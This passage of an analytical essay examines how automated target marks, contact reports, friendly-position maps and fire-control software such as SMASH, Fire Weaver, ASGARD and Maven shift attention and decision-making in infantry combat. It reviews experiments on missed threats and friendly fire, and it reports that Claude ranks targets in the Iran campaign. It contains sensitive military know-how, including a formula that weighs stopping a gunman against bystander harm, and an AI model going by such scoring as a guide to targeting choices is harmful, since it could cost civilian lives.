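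One trial in ten also included a nuclear device, placed within 15 degrees of a tank or a soldier. The display never marked the device, but the researchers made it stand out more from the background than the other targets. They also told participants that reporting it took priority over everything else.

The arrows greatly reduced the time people needed to find mines, without changing how many they found. But participants found the nuclear device 72% of the time when it was near an unmarked soldier and only 53% of the time when it was near a marked tank. They found almost all of the tanks and soldiers, so the device's rarity probably contributed at least as much as the arrow to their missing it.

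Yeh and colleagues conclude that the arrow drew attention to the expected target and away from the rest of the scene, which they call cognitive tunnelling. Participants may instead have missed the device because they stopped looking sooner. Each trial ended when the participant reported one object, and the arrow led people to the tank quickly. A sergeant could correct early stopping by drilling the squad to keep scanning after the first target. Tunnelling would be harder to correct, because a soldier can't easily tell when he is missing something. Tanks and soldiers also look different, so the arrow may not account for the whole gap.

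A symbol may also obscure the object it marks. When symbols lay directly over the terrain rather than in a fixed place on the display, participants were slightly less accurate at telling friend from enemy, and Army participants were also 0.6 seconds slower. The researchers had warned that a lock-on symbol might hide which way a target was facing, which was how participants told the two sides apart. This can't fully explain the results, because the comparison included soldiers who had no lock-on symbol.

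Later experiments by Yeh and Wickens, as Warden and colleagues describe them, support the main result. In one, soldiers received a cue that was right 85% of the time, either on a hand-held screen or as an arrow in a head-mounted display. The head-mounted arrow helped more than the hand-held cue when it was right and misled more when it was wrong. Head-mounted cues also led people to miss more of the unmarked, high-priority threats.

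### A checkpoint where marks did no harm

Gardony and colleagues (2022), in *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality*, found no such drawback. They had 40 active-duty soldiers guard a checkpoint in a virtual-reality headset. A figure in camouflage walked towards them among civilians, and they had to decide from his uniform whether to shoot him or let him pass. They also had to report any civilian who appeared in a nearby window. Each soldier did the task in three conditions, with a yellow box around the figure, a soft yellow glow around him, or no mark. The software also wrongly marked about a third of the civilians in the street.

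The soldiers reported 87.5% of the people in the windows, and the marks made no clear difference to that rate. Soldiers spotted the approaching figure no sooner with a mark than without one and made about as many mistakes about which side he was on. When a box marked him, they let him come slightly closer before deciding, to 25 metres on average instead of 27.7.

This does not refute the 1998 result, because the experiment gave the marks little chance to draw attention. The figure always started from one of four places, so the soldiers already knew roughly where to look, and the marks were unlikely to distract them from anything else. The soldiers could also easily anticipate the people in the windows, who appeared on about 80% of trials, always in one of the same four windows, and kept moving, whereas the nuclear device appeared on 10% of trials and could be almost anywhere. Gardony and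 colleagues mention most of these limits.

Marks therefore seem to do the most harm when the unmarked thing is rare and unexpected. They might do very little harm when a sentry is watching four known windows. A patrol that has walked the same quiet road for a month faces conditions closer to those of the 1998 experiment, and an ambush is the kind of event it would miss.

With the soft glow, soldiers reported 81% of the people who appeared in a window while the soldier was looking at the approaching figure, compared with 90% when the timing didn't depend on where the soldier was looking. The researchers treat this sign of a problem as tentative. The glow also seemed to flicker, and several soldiers said it hurt their eyes. With the glow, soldiers rated their frustration at 45, compared with 36 with no mark, and spent more time looking at the roads, buildings and sky.

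### Missing marks and false marks

Software can fail to mark objects it should or mark objects it shouldn't. In *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*, Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018) compared the two errors. They asked 140 students and online workers to click on every tank in pictures of grassland. For one group the software left some tanks unmarked, and for the other it marked every tank but also some houses. The software's reliability ranged from 25% to 100%.

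When the software failed to mark some tanks, people searched for longer but were never worse at finding tanks than they were with no marks, even when it left out three tanks in four. False marks did much more damage, and even a fairly small number made people miss more tanks than they missed unaided. Over the whole experiment, the group with false marks was more than four times as likely to miss a tank and twice as likely to click on something that wasn't one. Both kinds of mistake were more common at long range, where people could not easily check a mark.

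Differences between the tasks may explain why the first result seems to contradict the nuclear-device experiment. In the tank task, participants knew that the software left some tanks unmarked, because a training session had shown them a very poor version. The unmarked tanks looked just like the marked ones, and participants had no time limit. People can evidently make up for missing marks if they know what is missing and have time to look for it, but a squad under fire may have neither the knowledge nor the time.

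The second result is strange because the software had marked every tank shown to the false-mark group, yet people still failed to click on some of them. Monfort and colleagues suggest that the clutter overwhelmed people and they gave up. The search times fit this explanation, because people spent less time on each picture as false marks increased.

However, the design may exaggerate the difference. At 25% reliability, the group with missing marks had 36 tanks to find, while the group with false marks had 9 tanks among 27 marked houses. People tend to search less carefully when targets are scarce, which may explain some of the difference. A fairer test would give both groups the same number of tanks.

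The two groups trusted the software almost equally, although their performance differed greatly. A soldier might therefore set his display to mark anything suspicious and feel safer while finding fewer real threats. Monfort and colleagues recommend limiting how far soldiers can raise the sensitivity, which complicates the case for letting platoons choose their own thresholds.

Earlier reviews estimated that software must be about 70% accurate before it helps, according to Monfort (2017) in *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task*. That figure averages many different tasks, and the 2018 results suggest that no single threshold applies. In the 2018 task, the effect depended on the type of error. Software that left tanks unmarked did no harm even when its accuracy was well below 70%, but software that marked houses could do harm even at accuracies well above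 70%.

Experts' searches also change with the reliability of the software. Setter, Marciano and colleagues (2007) tested 12 professional analysts of radar images. When the software's automatic marks were more reliable, the analysts found more real targets but also reported more false ones. The researchers concluded that the more reliable marks had made the analysts readier to call something a target but had not improved their ability to tell targets from other objects.

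### Why recognition software is brittle on foot

How often marks are missing or false depends on the software, and infantry work is difficult for it. Tweedell calls current AI for small arms brittle and says that aided target recognition can fail when an enemy changes his appearance or tactics. The software learns from images in which someone has already labelled the people and vehicles. Relevant military images are very difficult to get, and labelling them accurately takes time.

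Moore (2023) explains in *Adaptability of Computer Vision at the Tactical Edge* that a model learns the colours, shapes and backgrounds in its training images, and also the characteristics of the camera that took them. Dust, camouflage or a new camera can therefore make its predictions unreliable. Moore proposes that troops measure where the model is uncertain, collect and label new images there, and retrain it. This might work for a headquarters tracking a new type of tank over several weeks, but it would not help the first squad to meet the tank. Somebody near the front would also have to label the images.

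Mounting the camera on a rifle creates another problem, because the software can lose the target when the soldier swings the barrel away. Tweedell describes using motion sensors on the weapon to keep the box fixed to the target's last known position in the surroundings. This should steady the display, but if the target has since moved, the box will direct the soldier to the wrong place.

Uneven training data can also give marks a meaning that nobody intended. Reiner, Hollands and Jamieson (2017), in *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System*, studied this possibility with 28 soldiers in a virtual environment, using a detector that was more likely to mark one side than the other. Suppose such a detector marks 90% of enemies and 60% of friends, and there are equal numbers of each. A marked figure is then an enemy 60% of the time, and an unmarked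 one only 20% of the time. A soldier who notices this pattern has a reason to ignore unmarked figures, and may therefore overlook the enemies that the detector missed.

Tweedell's slides date from 2022 and Moore's paper is a proposal without an experiment, so neither gives an error rate for today's much stronger vision models. Newer models have probably eased the shortage of data, since a model already trained on a huge variety of images should need fewer military ones. They are less likely to have solved deliberate concealment, because an enemy can keep changing his disguise until it works. The software would need to perform well on video from moving rifles, in unfamiliar places, against people trying to fool it, and high scores on ordinary photographs wouldn't show that it can.

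### A squad with too little time to look

Most of these experiments tested one person looking at one scene. *Virtual Environment Study of Sensor Mix Effects on Ground Soldiers' Situational Awareness* (Turner and Carstens, 2004) tested whole squads. Forty Canadian infantrymen, in four squads of ten, attacked and then defended buildings in a simulated village. Each wore a small screen on his forearm that showed information from one of four sets of sensors. The researchers paused the action to ask them about things such as the enemy's location, numbers and intentions. The table gives the average share of correct answers.

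| Stage | Sound, vibration and magnetic sensors | Plus a drone | Plus fixed cameras in the village | Plus automatic target detection, more cameras and a second drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 17% | 20% | 30% | 29% |
| After the attack | 18% | 9% | 28% | 22% |
| Planning the defence | 31% | 36% | 37% | 35% |
| Defence | 22% | 33% | 31% | 39% |
| Overall | 22% | 24% | 32% | 30% |

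The fixed cameras made the clearest difference. They let soldiers see for themselves what was happening in the village, and soldiers often used them to confirm something they already suspected. Adding automatic detection did not significantly improve results overall. It may have helped in the defence, when the squad stayed in one place, but the gain fell just short of the researchers' standard for significance.

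This is weak evidence against automatic detection. Detection was added last, together with other equipment, when the cameras had perhaps already supplied most of what the squad could use. Each set of sensors was also always tested with the same version of the battle, although pilot tests had found the versions about equally difficult. Even with the best set, soldiers answered only about a third of the questions correctly.

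Turner and Carstens think the soldiers had very little time to watch their screens during the attack. A headset solves that problem by putting the information where the soldier is already looking. But a busy soldier can't ignore a box in front of his eyes as easily as a screen on his forearm.

The 9% in the table is an exception to the worry about omissions. In that version of the battle there were no enemies outside the village, so the sensors there had none to report. Many soldiers wrongly assumed that enemies were there anyway, and the researchers attributed this to distrust of the sensors. These soldiers had not treated a lack of alerts as proof of safety.

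The US Army's experience with IVAS provides little evidence about attention, because the headset's physical problems obscured any effect of its display. Users complained about the device as a whole, so their complaints don't show whether marks on the display helped soldiers find targets or made them miss others, and the marks have no effect when soldiers take the headset off. Trials of its successors have not yet shown this either. An army could find out by having the same squads search the same ground with the marks on and off, which would separate the effect of the marks from the effect of wearing the headset.

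### When a mark widens what a soldier can judge

Marks can help soldiers find more threats in total while making the unmarked ones more dangerous. Let m be the share of threats that the software marks. Let c be the chance that a soldier notices a marked threat, u the chance that he notices an unmarked one while other marks are on the display, and b the chance that he notices a threat with no marks at all. The marks increase the total he notices if:

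m > (b − u) / (c − u)

The nuclear-device experiment suggests that b, the share of threats a soldier notices without any marks, is roughly 72%, and that u is roughly 53%. If c is 98%, the software has to mark more than 42% of threats for soldiers to notice more threats with it than without it.

| Threats marked, out of ten | Threats noticed in total | Unmarked threats noticed | The same threats noticed with no marks on the display |
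|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8.9 | 1.1 of 2 | 1.4 of 2 |
| 6 | 8.0 | 2.1 of 4 | 2.9 of 4 |
| 4 | 7.1 | 3.2 of 6 | 4.3 of 6 |
| 2 | 6.2 | 4.2 of 8 | 5.8 of 8 |

An army that tests the software on familiar targets might measure the values in the first row and reasonably issue it. If the enemy then learns to hide from the software, the squad could end up in the third or fourth row without knowing, because the display doesn't show the threats the software misses. Soldiers who realised this would probably search harder, as the people looking for tanks did, and u would rise. The table also assumes there are no false marks. Any false marks would make every row worse.

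The calculation treats all threats as equal, but the ones the software misses may well be the worst, because an enemy who disguises himself is probably more dangerous than one who walks in the open.

A mark widens a soldier's judgement when it shows him something he would not have found in time, such as a figure in the dark or behind him, and still leaves him time to look elsewhere. He then has one more thing to decide about. A mark narrows his judgement when he would have found the target anyway and the mark ends his search early. In the 1998 experiment, participants missed about one more nuclear device in five when an arrow marked the neighbouring target. Nobody had told them to ignore the device, and every decision they made was their own. But if the arrow caused even part of that difference, then in some trials it kept them from noticing the most important object in the scene, and so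 from making any decision about it.

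## Whether automatic reports change who decides

A squad leader who reports an attack by radio decides what to mention, how to interpret it and whether to wait until he is sure. "Two shots from the mill, probably one man, we're dealing with it" gives the company commander a location, an estimate of the enemy and a reason to stay out of the fight. Software that infers contact from sounds and movements would send the location sooner and more precisely, but without the estimate or the reason.

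Armies mostly want automatic reports to remove the wait for a squad leader to report. A leader who is pinned down may not report for several minutes, and one who is killed never will. But a wait of half a minute can also give a leader time to find out that the shots came from a farmer scaring birds and don't need reporting.

| | What an automatic report adds | What it takes away |
|---|---|---|
| Squad leader | Free hands in the first seconds, and help even if he is wounded | The choice of what to say, when and to whom |
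| Platoon leader | Each squad's position and condition without asking | The time in which only he knew, and could act before the company did |
| Company and above | An earlier and more uniform picture | The sender's interpretation, and any sign of how sure he is |

The least obvious loss is the platoon leader's chance to decide first. When reports travel up one level at a time, he hears before the company does and can send help or decide that the squad needs none. If the report reaches both at once, the company commander may act before he does.

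Automatic reports can also use up some of the time they save, because a report with little detail prompts questions. Suppose a platoon's equipment sends 30 contact reports in an hour, 11 of them false. If the company calls back about each one and every answer takes 20 seconds, the squad leaders spend a total of ten minutes of that hour answering, some of it under fire.

Continuous tracking removes a less obvious kind of discretion. A corporal who left the ordered route because it looked mined could once explain himself afterwards, but a commander watching his position may now call him back at once. Dorn sees few technical or financial obstacles to United Nations missions tracking their own people, and considers the politics of continuous surveillance the harder problem.

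### When a map becomes permission to shoot

Blue-force tracking is the most established form of automatic reporting. *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (Bryant and Smith, 2011) tested how it affects the decision to fire. In each of two experiments, 24 staff, students and others recruited from local universities played an infantryman at a checkpoint in a modified video game. Figures walked into view one at a time, and the players had to shoot only the enemies. The players could tell the sides apart by uniform, weapon, way of walking and whether the rifle was aimed.

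In the first experiment, everyone did the task under three conditions: with no aid, with a device on the rifle that lit up blue when pointed at a friend, and with a handheld map that showed friends as blue dots in real time. In the second, everyone had the map, but in two of the four runs it showed where friends had been ten seconds earlier. The researchers told them about the delay only before the second delayed run. They discarded one person's results because of poor performance.

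Bryant and Smith drew the results as bar charts and printed few of the percentages, but their statistical tests make it possible to estimate the gaps. In both experiments the conditions fell into two groups, and for these designs the gap between the groups is roughly:

d = √(3FM / n)

F is the test statistic, M is the error variance and n is the number of people. For shots at friends, the formula gives a gap of about 8 percentage points in the first experiment and 18 in the second. The chart scales set an upper limit on each rate, which leaves the approximate ranges below.

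| Experiment | Condition | Enemies shot at | Friends shot at |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | No aid | About 10 points lower than with either aid | 8–16% |
| First | Rifle device | High | Under 8% |
| First | Live map | High | Under 8% |
| Second | Live map, first and last runs | Over 90% | Under 12% |
| Second | Map 10 seconds late, no warning | Over 90% | 18–30% |
| Second | Map 10 seconds late, with warning | Over 90% | 18–30% |

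The live map and the rifle device worked about equally well. Both led people to shoot more enemies and fewer friends. The delay undid much of this benefit, and telling people about the delay made no measurable difference.

More shots at friends can mean that people have become worse at telling the sides apart, or that they have become readier to fire at anyone. Psychologists call the ability to tell the sides apart sensitivity, and the general readiness to fire response bias. If H is the share of enemies shot at and A is the share of friends shot at, then:

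sensitivity = z(H) − z(A)

bias = ½[z(H) + z(A)]

The function z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 95% becomes about 1.64 and 5% becomes about −1.64. Someone who shoots at 95% of enemies and 5% of friends has a sensitivity of 3.3 and no bias. If he then shoots at 23% of friends and still at 95% of enemies, his sensitivity falls to 2.4 and his bias rises to about 0.45. A positive bias means that he is readier to fire. (Bryant and Smith's printed formula for bias has the opposite sign, but their text and results fit this version.)

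In the first experiment, both aids improved sensitivity. People tended to hold their fire when they had no aid and were somewhat too ready to fire when they had the live map. The second experiment did not reproduce that readiness, so the effect may be unreliable. But people were much readier to fire with the late map.

Bryant and Smith also concluded that the delay left sensitivity essentially unchanged, which seems doubtful. As the example shows, people who shoot at many more friends and about as many enemies should score lower on sensitivity too. The same formula, applied to the sensitivity scores, gives a difference of about 0.7 between the live and late runs. The experiment may have been too small to confirm a drop of that size.

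People were probably treating the map, which was meant to inform them, as permission to shoot. They saw a figure, found no blue dot at that spot and concluded that he was an enemy. This reasoning is sound if the map is live and no civilians are present. But if the map is ten seconds old, a friend walking at 1.5 metres a second could be 15 metres from his dot, and could be shot because the map shows no dot where he is. This explanation is an inference, because the researchers did not report when people looked at the map before firing.

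People who knew about the delay could have ignored the map and looked at the uniforms. In the first experiment, people with no aid relied on uniforms and shot at 8–16% of friends, a smaller share than people with the late map shot at in the second. A late map may therefore be worse than none, but this comparison is tentative because the experiments involved different people and the second had no run without a map.

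The design also makes it hard to tell why the warning failed, because the warned run always came straight after the unwarned one, when people may already have formed a habit. Tiredness doesn't explain the errors, since people again shot at far fewer friends when the live map returned. The instructions encouraged firing by telling players that the enemies planned to attack an orphanage, but players were told this in every condition.

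A ten-second delay is not unusually long. In earlier exercises, armies had treated updates within ten seconds as timely for vehicles, and Bryant and Smith wrote that tracking systems typically lagged by several minutes. After three minutes, a walking soldier could be 270 metres from the dot marking his position.

In these experiments the player still made every decision to fire, but the speed of the network helped determine whether he shot a friend. Players unaware of the delay lacked some of the information they needed to decide well, so judgement had partly shifted to the system. It is less clear whether judgement shifted for players who knew about the delay, because they had a reason to distrust the map and could still look at the figure.

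### How many reports a leader can use

Even accurate reports are of little use to a leader who has no time to read them. The National Research Council called managing sensor information the biggest challenge facing the squad. A squad needs information it can act on within seconds, while intelligence analysts may have minutes or hours to study their data. The council therefore wanted displays simple enough that soldiers would not have to interpret them, such as blue dots for approaching threats and red dots for fleeing ones.

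That example shows why the idea is dangerous. Blue dots on a tracking map mean friends, so a soldier who switched between the two displays could mistake an approaching enemy for a member of his own platoon. Even a simple display requires interpretation, which the designer does in advance by choosing what each symbol means.

*Cognitive Load and Situation Awareness for Soldiers* tested tactical decision-makers who received messages as text or sound through a battle management system, the software that shows commanders the state of a fight. They also responded to tones, a common way of measuring how much mental capacity a task leaves free. When messages came faster, they responded worse to the tones and knew less about the situation. They understood the situation better with spoken messages than with text, but responded worse to the tones.

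The results agreed only partly with an earlier study by Hollands, Spivak and Kramkowski. Spoken messages seemed more demanding, possibly because people had to listen for the tones and the messages at once. That would matter more on patrol than in an office, because a soldier listening to a message might miss footsteps behind him, even though speech may leave his eyes free.

*Modelling Workload on the Bison C3I*, which gives guidance for simulator tests of a Canadian mobile command post, offers some idea of a heavy load. It recommends giving an operator 40 to 50 messages in 20 minutes, five of them critical. These figures come from a test design, not from operations. If each message took ten seconds to read, the operator would spend about seven or eight minutes finding the five that mattered. A squad leader crossing a street could not do that, though an operator sitting in a vehicle might.

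Robots are another source of messages. In *Soldier–Robot Team Communication*, Barber, Abich and colleagues (2018) asked 29 soldiers from the US Army's officer candidate school to watch a simulated street for armed people. The soldiers could also ask a robot in another part of the city for a text or picture report on the threats around it.

The soldiers asked the robot for a report about once every 12 seconds on average. The task rewarded constant asking, because the robot had new information every ten seconds and the soldiers had to judge a route unsafe if three reports in a row were bad. The average therefore doesn't show that soldiers want reports that often.

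Soldiers requested fewer reports when they were busier. They requested 12.9 per route when 30 figures a minute appeared in their own street, and 9.2 when 60 did. They also spotted fewer of the armed people at the faster pace, 88% compared with 97%. For this reason, Barber and colleagues doubt that a robot should report at fixed intervals. Individuals also differed widely in how many reports they requested, so no single interval would have suited everyone.

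In another part of the experiment, the robot interrupted the soldiers every 15 to 20 seconds to ask which way to go or which building to watch. Soldiers chose correctly 72% of the time when arrows showed each possible route in full, and 55% of the time when short arrows showed only the direction. They found the longer arrows more demanding. Shortening a report may therefore make it easier to read but lead to more wrong choices. The simulation paused until the soldier answered, so the experiment could not measure how much the interruptions disrupted the soldiers.

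Software might choose better moments to interrupt. *Recognizing team context during simulated missions* (2012) analysed soldiers' positions and conversations, found three stationary and two movement patterns, and developed software that sorted their speech into categories. A system could use such cues to hold back routine messages until a squad had halted. But it would then be deciding which messages the squad leader could do without for a few minutes, and it might wrongly classify a message about a missing patrol as routine.

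### Up or down the chain of command

An army could test whether automatic reports change who decides by having the same companies carry out similar missions with and without the reports. It would count how often squads acted without asking and how many orders came from above. The available evidence is much weaker, because most of it is testimony from officers and officials, some of whom worked on the systems they describe.

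Blue-force tracking had its first large test in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, mostly in vehicles. AFCEA, an association for military communications professionals, published an account by an official named Plavcan, who said users could see what was happening and change their plans because "they were on the same map". This suggests units gained some freedom to coordinate, but it doesn't show whether they used it without permission. Plavcan also warned that users could not use the system to identify friendly forces before firing, because its data were not in real time.

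Friendly fire became less common. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Better “Blue Force” Tracking*, it caused 35 of 148 American battle deaths (24%) in the 1991 Gulf War and about 13 of 115 (about 11%) in the main combat phase of the 2003 Iraq War. Other battle deaths fell slightly, from 113 to about 102, so the share didn't fall simply because the enemy killed more Americans. But the forces, weapons and length of the fighting also differed, so we can't tell from these totals how much the tracking helped or who made the decisions.

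The testimony about Land Warrior in Iraq in 2007 also leaves unclear whether the system changed who made decisions. Its users praised the awareness it gave them, but a company leader who can see which buildings his squads have cleared may let the squads decide where to go next or send each one to the next building himself.

RAND, an American research institute, came closer to a measurement in 2005, when it compared a networked Stryker brigade with a light infantry brigade that lacked the network, using similar training exercises. The Stryker brigade made decisions faster and did better in the fighting. It also had armoured vehicles and a different organisation, so the network cannot explain all of the difference. Faster decisions at a brigade headquarters could leave squads with more freedom or less.

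Evidence from the war in Ukraine suggests that decisions have moved both down and up the chain of command. Volunteers developed Kropyva, a tablet app that lets troops share positions and targets and helps gunners calculate their fire. Delta, a shared digital map developed with the defence ministry, combines reports from drones, sensors and people. With such tools, a drone team can pass a target directly to a nearby battery instead of sending it up through a headquarters, which moves part of the decision down. But visitors to Ukrainian command posts have described commanders watching live drone video and directing small assault groups by radio.

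These accounts are compatible because they concern different decisions. Gunners can fire on a vehicle in the open under standing instructions, while commanders intervene in an assault on a trench, where video lets them see around corners that the soldiers can't. A commander's order may save the soldiers' lives, but it may also be wrong because the video doesn't show, for example, that two of them are out of ammunition. The accounts don't show how often either happens, and they concern live video and human reports at least as much as automatic reports.

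The US Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) should eventually provide better evidence. *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* (Ceder, 2026) reported in October that the Army was delivering it to I Corps, which commands troops in the Indo-Pacific. The corps hopes to have it in use throughout its units by the end of fiscal 2027, but its commander said the pace depends on resources, according to *Timing to roll out US Army’s NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*.

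The U.S. Army's *Accelerating Transformation* describes NGC2 as a shift from "traditional, hierarchical command structures" to a networked approach, which suggests that decisions will move down the hierarchy. Officers who have used the prototype describe a different change. One told The Washington Times (2025) that it would "put the commander back in command and control", in place of decisions by layers of staff. If so, decisions would move from many people at a headquarters to one person there, and squads would not necessarily gain any freedom.

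According to an essay from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, company commanders may get more decisions than they can handle. A division has staff to deal with the incoming data, but a company has very few. The essay criticises the Army for measuring networks by speed and capacity rather than by how many decisions per hour they push onto a company commander. This is an argument, not a finding, but the Army could easily count those decisions.

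A company commander who must respond to 40 alerts an hour has more decisions to make, but not necessarily more authority. If he can only accept what the software proposes or pass the alert upwards, he has gained hardly any room for judgement. The Army would therefore have to record both how many decisions he made and how many he could have made differently.

In July 2026 the Army tested NGC2 for ten days with some 10,000 participants, Army Times reported. An exercise of that size could have produced such counts, but the public accounts consist mostly of officers' assessments. The network can also be fragile. According to DefenseScoop (2026), some soldiers laid T-shirts soaked in iced water over overheated antennas to keep them working. When an antenna fails, a squad leader who is used to his company commander watching and advising may suddenly have to make decisions without him, when neither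 can see the other's position.

### Responses that start before anyone reads the report

Some automatic reports trigger a response before anyone reads them. The National Research Council describes force-protection sensors that warn of a threat and may then direct an interceptor against it. A rocket fired from 100 metres away can arrive in under a second, so nobody could read a warning and approve the interception in time. People make that decision beforehand. They choose what the sensor should treat as a rocket, and a commander switches the system on.

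Most soldiers would probably accept this for a rocket in flight, since waiting would defeat the purpose. Contact reports are different because they could trigger many kinds of response. If 11 of them in an hour were false, turning a camera towards the squad each time would do almost no harm, but firing artillery at the supposed source of the shots could mean 11 strikes on places with no enemy.

The software might be identical in both cases. The person who connects the report to the response therefore makes a much larger decision than the person who set the threshold, and may not know how that person chose it. An engineer could reasonably have set it low because a watch officer would check each report. If another team later uses the same reports to launch drones, that team removes the check that justified the setting.

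NGC2's design makes this kind of reuse easy. The nine companies are building applications on one shared base of data, so one company's output can become another's input. Much of the system's appeal is that a contact report could reach medics, gunners and supply staff without anyone retyping it. But reuse would also require the Army to review a report's error rate again each time an application put it to a new use.

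Friendly positions could cause the same problem. Maj. Walt Ange, who leads the 4th Infantry Division's cell for coordinating air and ground operations, told The Washington Times that NGC2 had cut decisions to strike a target "from minutes to, right now, seconds". Previously, it could take up to 20 minutes to check that the airspace, the soldiers on the ground and the weapon were ready. This is Ange's own account, and it includes no error rate for either method.

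A faster check may well be a better one if the positions are current. If they are several minutes old, artillery staff can mistake an empty patch on the map for permission to fire, as the players at the checkpoint did. A 20-minute check leaves time for someone to radio the platoon and ask where it is, but in a few seconds the staff can only go by the position on the map.

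## Who decides when the system picks the target or times the shot

To engage a target, people or programs must nominate it, identify it as an enemy, approve the use of force, assign a shooter and release the shot. A lone rifleman may do all of this in two seconds. In a networked force, different people and programs can handle the five steps, and each person may assume that someone else has thought the decision through carefully.

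The steps involve very different amounts of judgement. When a squad under fire sees a figure on a roof, identifying him and approving force settle whether anyone should shoot him, while releasing the shot mostly settles whether the bullet hits. Assigning a shooter also involves judgement, because the choice between a rifle and a mortar may decide whether the family on the floor below survives. Nomination determines who is considered as a target, though it doesn't commit anyone to act, so a resident whom the software never flags runs no risk from a hurried approval.

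Some designs hold fire until a person acts, while others fire unless a person intervenes. If the operator is distracted for ten seconds, the first kind delays the shot and the second can fire.

### Sights that compute the aim or time the shot

The XM157 is the sight for the US Army's new squad rifle and machine gun. The soldier points a laser at the target to measure the distance, and a small computer uses that distance, the air pressure, the temperature and the known flight of the bullet to calculate a corrected aim point. This appears in the eyepiece, and the soldier places it on the target and fires. All five steps stay with people. If the laser hits the wall behind the target, the aim point will be wrong and the soldier will probably miss, but he will still have chosen the target himself.

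The XM157 can also exchange data wirelessly with a soldier's other equipment. A later version could therefore show a mark on a target that someone else has nominated. That would affect judgement far more than the ballistic computer does, even though the rifle would look the same.

SMASH, a rifle sight from the Israeli company Smart Shooter, automates the timing of the shot. The user picks a target in the sight, presses a button to lock on to it, then pulls and holds the trigger. The computer tracks the target, predicts where it will be and lets the rifle fire only when the bullet's path should meet it. If the user releases the trigger first, the rifle doesn't fire. The British and US armies bought SMASH to shoot down small drones, which riflemen otherwise rarely hit.

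The computer times the shot, but only while the soldier authorises it by holding the trigger. Unlike with an ordinary rifle, he can change his mind after pulling the trigger. If the man in the sight drops his weapon, the soldier can let go, but noticing and reacting might take half a second, and the rifle may fire in that time. If he has held the trigger for two seconds when the rifle fires, his decision to shoot is two seconds old. A child could also run into the line of fire, and a computer calculating the shot for the locked target won't necessarily take account of the child.

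Better aim also makes a wrong identification more dangerous. Suppose soldiers fire at 100 people, five of whom are civilians they have misidentified. If they have a 30% chance of hitting each person, they hit 28.5 enemies and 1.5 civilians on average. If the sight raises that chance to 80%, they hit 76 enemies and four civilians. Civilians make up 5% of those hit in both cases, and there should also be fewer stray bullets with the better sight. But the chance of missing a misidentified civilian falls from 70% to 20%, so soldiers need to identify their targets correctly more often before firing.

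With both sights, the soldier makes the decisive judgement, provided he found the target himself. Drones are a harder case than they look, because a tracking box on a small quadcopter doesn't show who is flying it, and both sides in a war may fly the same commercial model.

### Software that matches targets to shooters

Rafael, an Israeli state-owned arms company, sells a system called Fire Weaver that connects everyone who can see a target with everyone who can shoot at it. A soldier or a sensor marks a target, and the software compares the available weapons by position, line of sight, suitability and ammunition. It then selects a shooter and shows the target in that shooter's sight. Rafael aims to cut the time between seeing and firing to seconds.

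The software automates the fourth step, and that step contains a moral choice. Rafael hasn't published its formula, but any such program needs some way to rank its options. A simple one would be:

score = P − aT − cH

Here P is the chance of stopping the gunman, T is the delay in seconds and H is the number of bystanders the weapon would hurt on average. The designer chooses the weights a and c. Suppose a sniper has a 60% chance of stopping the gunman on the roof but needs 40 seconds to get into position, and would hurt nobody else. A mortar has a 70% chance, needs 20 seconds and would hurt 0.3 bystanders on average. If a is 0.005, the sniper scores 0.4 and the mortar scores 0.6 − 0.3c. The software therefore picks the mortar whenever c is below about 0.67, which means whenever the designer has given harm to one bystander less than two-thirds of the weight given to stopping the gunman.

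A platoon leader choosing between the sniper and the mortar would weigh the same things, without numbers and perhaps badly, but he would know he was weighing them. If the program offers only "mortar", he may mistake it for a technical answer about range and availability.

Matching also separates the person who identified the target from the person who fires. The observer may be 300 metres away with a clear view of the roof, while the selected shooter sees only a parapet with a symbol on it. He can refuse to fire, but he has no evidence of his own on which to base that decision. The observer might have marked the figure as worth watching and expected the shooter to check. In an ordinary squad they would sort this out in a few words, such as "the one in the blue shirt, has he got a rifle?" If the system saves seconds, it may well do so by removing that exchange.

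Britain's Project ASGARD applies the same idea over longer distances. The British Army tried it with NATO forces in Estonia in May 2025. It links drones, software and long-range weapons so that staff can pass a target to a weapon within minutes. The army says a person remains responsible for the decision to fire. That person is usually at a headquarters, so the soldier nearest the target may have no part in the decision. An exercise can show whether the links work and how fast they are, but because nobody dies if an officer approves a bad target, it can't show how often officers would refuse one in a real war.

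### Maven in the war with Iran

The Maven Smart System automates more of the targeting process than any rifle sight, although people formally approve every strike. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Maven lets staff plan strikes by clicking and dragging in one program. American officials told Klare (2026) that the system identified top-priority targets in the Iran campaign and helped choose the weapons (*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*).

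Accounts differ on what Claude, Anthropic's language model, does inside the targeting system. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Claude ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts legal justifications for strikes. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* describes a smaller role, in which Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The difference may be partly in wording, because an officer with 1,000 points of interest and a few hours will probably start with those the software ranked first and may never reach the rest.

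Giving a lawyer a drafted legal justification also affects approval. The lawyer then looks for errors in the draft, which is probably a less thorough check than having to find reasons why the strike is lawful and possibly finding none.

| System | Nominates | Identifies | Approves force | Assigns the shooter | Releases the shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XM157 | Soldier | Soldier | Soldier or leader | Soldier or leader | Soldier |
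| SMASH | Soldier | Soldier | Soldier or leader | Soldier or leader | Software, while the soldier holds the trigger |
| Fire Weaver | Soldiers and sensors | Mainly the observer | Commander or shooter | Software | Shooter |
| ASGARD | Drones, software and staff | Staff, with software | Officer | Staff, with software | Weapon's operator |
| Maven | Software and analysts | Analysts, with software | Commander | Staff, with software | Aircraft or ship's crew |

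Every row of the table lists a person under "approves force". The table doesn't show how much that person still has to decide when a target reaches them, which depends heavily on how many targets arrive and how fast.

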